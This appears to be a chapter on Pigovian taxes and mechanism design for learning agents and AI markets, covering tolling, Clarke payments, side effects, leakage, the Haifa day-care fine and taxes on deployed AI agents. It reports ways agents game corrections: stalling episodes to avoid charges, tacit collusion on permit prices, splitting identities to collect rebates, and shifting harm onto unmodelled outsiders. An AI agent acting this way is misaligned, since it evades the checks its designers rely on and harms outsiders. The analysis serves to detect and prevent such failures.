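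Suppose a road takes 10 minutes and its marginal-cost toll is 6.

| Money weight | Toll | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (6 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.25 = 34 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 34 = 16 |
| 0.75 | (6 + 0.75 × 10) / 0.75 = 18 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 18 = 16 |

Both drivers bear a cost of 16, the travel time plus the marginal-cost toll. Each driver's cost equals this sum on every road, so all drivers rank routes as if they valued time and money equally, and ordinary marginal-cost tolling works again.

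These tolls are not Pigovian taxes in money terms, because the two drivers cause the same delay but one pays almost twice as much. They are also higher than necessary, since multiplying the marginal-cost toll by (1 − η)/η gives tolls of 18 and 2, and each driver would still rank routes in the same order. GTQ-learning would even charge every driver 1 for using Pigou's highway, where nobody delays anyone.

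The high tolls make rebates more important. GTQ-learning returns a chosen share of the revenue, up to all of it. Drivers with the same start and destination split the rebate from their tolls equally. Since they all get the same amount whichever route they take, the rebate doesn't affect which route they choose.

Returning the revenue in equal shares works only in large groups. With 1,000 drivers, each gets back only a thousandth of their own toll. If five learning agents shared their taxes equally, each would get back a fifth of its own, so a tax of 5 would act like a tax of 4. A designer can avoid this reduction by dividing each agent's tax among the other four.

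Drivers can lower their tolls by exaggerating how much they care about money. If the driver with a weight of 0.25 claims 0.75, the toll falls from 34 to 18 and the driver's cost from 16 to 12. To discourage this, the system checks every 100 rounds how often each driver chose a route other than the lowest-cost one under the stated weight, with a limit that allows for some random exploration. A driver who exceeds the limit pays a penalty equal to the marginal-cost tolls for the whole period and can then state a new weight. In the example, the penalty is 6 per trip, more than the 4 saved by lying.

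The check uses only drivers' behaviour, so it cannot detect a driver who reports a false weight but would take the same route under the true one. This lie does not harm traffic, but the driver pays too little. Drivers could also lie about their destinations, a problem Ramos and colleagues leave to future work.

The simulations covered 15 road networks, with 1,700 to 360,600 drivers. The table shows how far average travel time exceeded the best possible, averaged over the networks. The second method is an earlier one from some of the same researchers.

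| Drivers' money weights | GTQ-learning, no rebate | GTQ-learning, half returned | Earlier toll-based learning | Delta-tolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Widely spread around 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

GTQ-learning did best when preferences varied, but the other methods came within 2% of the best possible time without asking drivers anything. In a separate test with varied preferences and no rebates, lying raised the gap from 0.5% to 0.9%, and the check brought it back to 0.5%. Lying therefore hardly affected traffic in these simulations, though it matters more for who pays.

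### Why Clarke payments do not balance

GTQ-learning can return all its revenue because a driver's own report hardly changes the driver's rebate. Clarke payments can't all be returned to the group. In the auction described earlier, the first bidder values item A at 6, the second values item B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9. The first two win and pay 4 and 3, and someone outside the group has to keep the total of 7.

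Suppose the auctioneer instead shares the money equally, so that each bidder gets back 2.33. If the third bidder now falsely claims to value the pair at 10, the first two still win, but their payments rise to 5 and 4. The third bidder's share rises to 3, so it gains by lying. Sharing the revenue this way removes the reason to be honest, because a bidder can now change its own refund by changing what the others pay.

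Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may have any preferences, no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and also balance its budget.

As a compromise, Boi Faltings proposed in 2005 to ignore one agent at random and give it the others' payments. If the auctioneer leaves out the third bidder, the first two get their items for free, and the total value is 11. If the auctioneer leaves out either of the others, the third bidder wins both items, which it values at 9, and pays the excluded bidder. The budget always balances and nobody gains by lying, but the average value falls from 11 to about 9.7.

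A designer who can read every agent's reward needs no reports, so this problem doesn't arise.

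## Finding the ways the correction fails

Some failures show up in figures a regulator already collects. For example, a chemical plant's waste rises while officials are setting its baseline, a toll swings between two values, or a driver's routes don't match the preferences the driver reported. Other failures are harder to notice because the agents pay the tax, the measured harm falls and measured social welfare rises. To find these, the designer has to look at something the tax doesn't measure.

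### Harm that appears in no agent's reward

The tax on a learning agent equals the reward the other agents lose because of its action, so it excludes harm to anyone who has no reward in the simulation.

Suppose the agents in Cleanup clear waste by pushing it downstream to a village. Each piece they clear lets the other agents pick two more apples but does damage worth 3 to the villagers. The formula counts only the apples, so it adds a subsidy of 2 per piece when the right correction is a charge of 1. Training makes the agents push more waste downstream, and the total of their rewards goes up. The designer couldn't detect the mistake from those rewards and would have to test the village's water.

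AI safety researchers study a similar problem they call side effects, which are changes an agent makes to the world that its objective doesn't mention. A robot taking the shortest path across a room might break a vase in its way. Penalising every such change would also discourage helpful ones. Dario Amodei and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that the aim is to avoid negative externalities, because "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

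Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build on this remark. In the basic version of their method, one agent finishes its task and others then use whatever it leaves behind. When the agent finishes, its last reward becomes

α₁·(own reward) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind. Each V is a guess at how much return others could still get from that state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent's own reward and the others' future returns get, respectively. At every earlier step, the agent receives α₁ times its own reward.

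One of their test environments has a factory with a single key. Suppose an agent loses 10 in total if it drops the key near its own exit, and the next workers then lose 20 looking for it. If the agent returns the key, it loses 12 and they lose 14. With α₁ and γ at 1, the agent returns the key if 6·α₂ is more than 2, or α₂ is above a third. At an α₂ of 1, the agent counts others' losses in full, as it would under a Pigovian tax, while a lower value works like a tax set below the harm.

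Another version counts the others' returns only up to what they could have had at the start, so the agent loses reward for leaving them worse off than that but gains none for making them better off. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the agent might still do damage and then just enough good to offset it.

The agent doesn't need to know exactly who the others are, but it will ignore anyone whose interests appear in none of the guesses. When others' rewards are unknown, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent apply some of its own rewards to them. This works only if the agent and the others want similar things. For example, a robot that can't feel cold would see no harm in leaving a door open in winter.

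If the designer knows about the outsiders, a simpler remedy is to add them to the simulation as an extra agent. Ng and colleagues do this for a shared resource, representing it as an agent that takes no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. The village could likewise be an agent with a reward of −3 for each piece of waste, and the ordinary tax formula would then give the right charge of 1. Someone still has to notice the village and set the damage from each piece at 3.

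### Rewards on different scales

Multiplying all of a self-interested learner's rewards by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best for it. The scale of the rewards is therefore arbitrary until the designer adds a tax, which depends on comparing one agent's gains with another's losses.

Suppose agent A can take two actions. Each costs agent B 5, but the first earns A 2 and the second earns A 8. A should take only the second. The table shows what A gains from each action after the tax.

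| Scale of the rewards | Action that earns A 2 | Action that earns A 8 | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | 3 | only the worthwhile action |
| A's rewards multiplied by 10 | 15 | 75 | both |
| B's rewards multiplied by 10 | −48 | −42 | neither |

A designer can test for this problem by doubling one agent's rewards and training the group again. If the agents now behave differently, the result depends on the weight given to each agent, and the designer has to justify those weights. Owners who write their own agents' reward functions have an incentive to scale them up.

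Patience has a similar effect. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, so the more patient agent counts ten times as much in a sum of returns. Ng and colleagues cite a theorem about groups whose members discount the future differently. If such a group never picks a policy when another would be better for everyone, it ends up with the policy its most patient member likes best.

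The designer could rescale every agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but this would also erase real differences. In the ambulance game described earlier, a delay might then count as much for an ordinary car as for the ambulance. Charging in money provides a common unit, but then Marshall's warning about adding up the gains of rich and poor people applies.

No formula can determine the weights, but a designer can at least state them openly by using the caring coefficients. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a follow-up to the work on considerate agents, presents the approach as a way to build AI that serves people with different values.

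Even when agents' values are measured accurately on a common scale, one agent can dominate the decision. Ng and colleagues discuss the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available resources into paperclips. Suppose ten other agents each value stopping it at 50. If continuing is worth 400 to the maximiser, a mechanism that picks the option with the highest total value stops production. If continuing is worth 1,000, production goes on and the maximiser makes a Clarke payment of 500. They accept that their mechanism can't restrain an agent whose welfare outweighs everyone else's combined, and suggest adding other controls, such as partial lotteries.

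### Harm that moves out of the tax's reach

A carbon tax can reduce emissions at home and raise them abroad, which economists call leakage. Suppose a tax cuts a country's steel emissions by 10 million tonnes, but foreign steelworks take over some of the orders and emit 4 million tonnes more. The net reduction is 6 million tonnes, and the leakage rate is 40%. If the foreign steelworks are polluting enough, total emissions can even rise. Leakage is likely if a country makes less steel but uses as much as before, importing the difference.

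Studies of the European Union's permit market have mostly found little leakage. This is weak evidence about the effect of a high carbon price, because permits were cheap for years and the industries most likely to leave received most of theirs free.

The EU is phasing out the free permits and has introduced a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. From January 2026, it applies to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is based on the European permit price, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €70. A European steelmaker without free permits pays €140 per tonne of steel. An importer whose supplier has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide owes €100, which brings the total to the same €140.

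The charge doesn't help European steelmakers compete in other countries, and it initially leaves out most finished goods that contain steel. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces the charge without reducing emissions. The charge is too new for anyone to know how much leakage it prevents.

Learning agents can avoid a charge by putting it off. In Alamdari and colleagues' basic method, the others' losses enter the agent's reward only when it finishes its task. If the loss is large and waiting carries no penalty, the agent does best by never finishing, so a designer should check whether episodes get longer. The researchers proved that if every step carries a penalty, the best policy always finishes, provided that finishing is possible from any state and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The designer could also charge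 the agent for the others' losses at every step.

Agents that buy permits can together hold down the price. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries bidding for 15,000 pollution permits a day, sold in five batches. The higher bidder won each batch and paid the other's bid. When both refineries bid what the next batch was worth to them, they paid $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit. When each learned to maximise its own profit, the average price fell to about $100. When they learned from their joint profit, as two plants with the same owner might, the price fell to zero, although they never communicated.

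The cap still limited pollution to 15,000 tons a day, so this failure did no direct environmental harm. But the public lost the revenue, and a regulator judging by the permit price would have concluded that cutting pollution cost nothing. A minimum price would limit the problem, and a tax at a fixed rate avoids it. Ng and colleagues also describe a more complex payment rule that withstands collusion and balances its budget, but it requires the mechanism to estimate every agent's values itself.

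### When a charge looks like permission

A charge can also increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The contract didn't mention a penalty for lateness.

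The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
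|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at about twice its old level, and stayed there after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have been careful at first because they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. They may then have inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after it was cancelled. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and then as a service they could buy once there was a fine.

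Suppose guilt deterred parents as much as a 15-shekel fine would, so they were late only when the extra time was worth more than 15 shekels to them. If a fine of 10 removes the guilt, they will be late whenever the time is worth more than 10, and lateness will rise. A fine of 20 would reduce lateness below its level before any fine. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

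By Pigou's standard, more lateness isn't necessarily a failure. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine usually at least equaled what a babysitter would have charged for the wait. But the owner kept the money, and the teachers who waited got nothing extra. Their loss is also hard to price, because a teacher who is already waiting with one child loses almost nothing more when a second parent is late. The study shows that a small charge can have the opposite of its intended effect, but it doesn't show whether there was too much lateness at the end.

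A French town got a better result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and explained it by pointing to the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

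These features address both explanations of the Haifa result, because parents knew that something worse than a fine could follow and the town kept presenting lateness as inconsiderate. But the town introduced them all together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Lateness was also much rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% in the Haifa centres that introduced the fine. In a later online survey, people who imagined the day-care situation also said they would be late less often under a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it ended. Survey answers may not match what busy parents do, but the Haifa result clearly doesn't hold in general.

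A regulator can check for this effect by introducing the charge in some places first. If the behaviour increases there, the regulator can test a higher rate. Some people object to pollution charges, however high, because they consider it wrong to sell the right to do harm. Kelleher (2024) surveys such ethical questions and finds that economic models disregard many of the objections.

A self-interested learning agent feels no guilt, so a charge can't crowd guilt out. But its owner might still feel less responsible for harm the agent has been charged for.

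### Taxes on deployed AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Pigovian taxes for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. One example is a shared database that agents search by meaning. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so the database would charge a fee for each new entry, based partly on how closely the entry resembles verified ones already there. An entry that is 95% redundant would cost a lot, and new, verifiable information would cost little.

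The paper also suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on taxes that economists have proposed to calm financial trading. Sending a message costs an agent almost nothing, so it can flood others with offers or requests. The paper does not test either tax.

The database fee depends on similarity rather than harm. Suppose a redundant entry adds a thousandth of a penny to the cost of each search. It does 50p of harm if agents search the database 50,000 times before someone deletes it, but only half a penny if they search 500 times. A second, independent report of the same fact can even be useful, because it confirms the first.

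Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that wider use would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. Whoever builds the estimator would in effect set the tax. If the database's operator builds it and keeps the revenue, the operator gains by overstating the harm. An agent could also reword old text until it looks new. Someone independent could detect both problems by regularly measuring whether searches improve as fee revenue or measured redundancy changes.

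The interaction tax has the weakness that *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* found in uniform taxes, since an agent pays as much to send a useful offer as to send spam. Tomašev and colleagues also want automatic safeguards that raise the cost of transactions for unusually fast agents. These would target the harm better, but the cost could oscillate like responsive tolls.

Whether an agent gains by splitting into many depends on how the fee works. At a flat penny per message, 1,000 messages cost £10 whether one agent sends them or ten agents send 100 each. If each agent's first 100 messages are free, the single agent pays £9 and the ten pay nothing. Equal rebates also reward splitting. Suppose ten agents, each with a different owner, share £190 in revenue and receive £19 each. If one of them splits into ten, nineteen agents receive £10 each, and the owner of the ten new agents collects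 £100.

Tomašev and colleagues partly address this elsewhere in their proposal by requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The market could then apply free allowances and rebates to owners instead of agents, though an owner with several companies might still get around this. A flat tax on interactions also creates the opposite incentive, because an owner could merge ten agents into one to avoid the tax on messages between them.

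Both taxes could miss people outside the market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. A fee based only on slower searches or unwanted messages doesn't include that risk. They also cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If the market values outcomes by what agents bid or earn, people with better assistants may count for more.

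Collecting the taxes requires control over the market. A database can refuse entries from agents that haven't paid, but Ng and colleagues see no fundamental way to enforce their charges on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet. But as such a market becomes more useful, it has to affect the outside world more.

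A government could tax the companies instead. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare several such taxes, each of which can miss some of the computing. A tax on the use of AI services misses most of the computing used to train models. Companies can avoid a tax on purchased computing by building their own data centres. A tax on data centres' electricity and water covers both training and use, but companies may move the work to another state or country. Faivre and Cen still consider taxes useful, partly because governments already know how to collect them and could spend the revenue on oversight or on people whom AI harms. But they warn that companies may treat a tax as a moral licence. They also doubt that governments should tax privacy violations and discrimination, because putting a price on these harms implies that some amount of them is acceptable.
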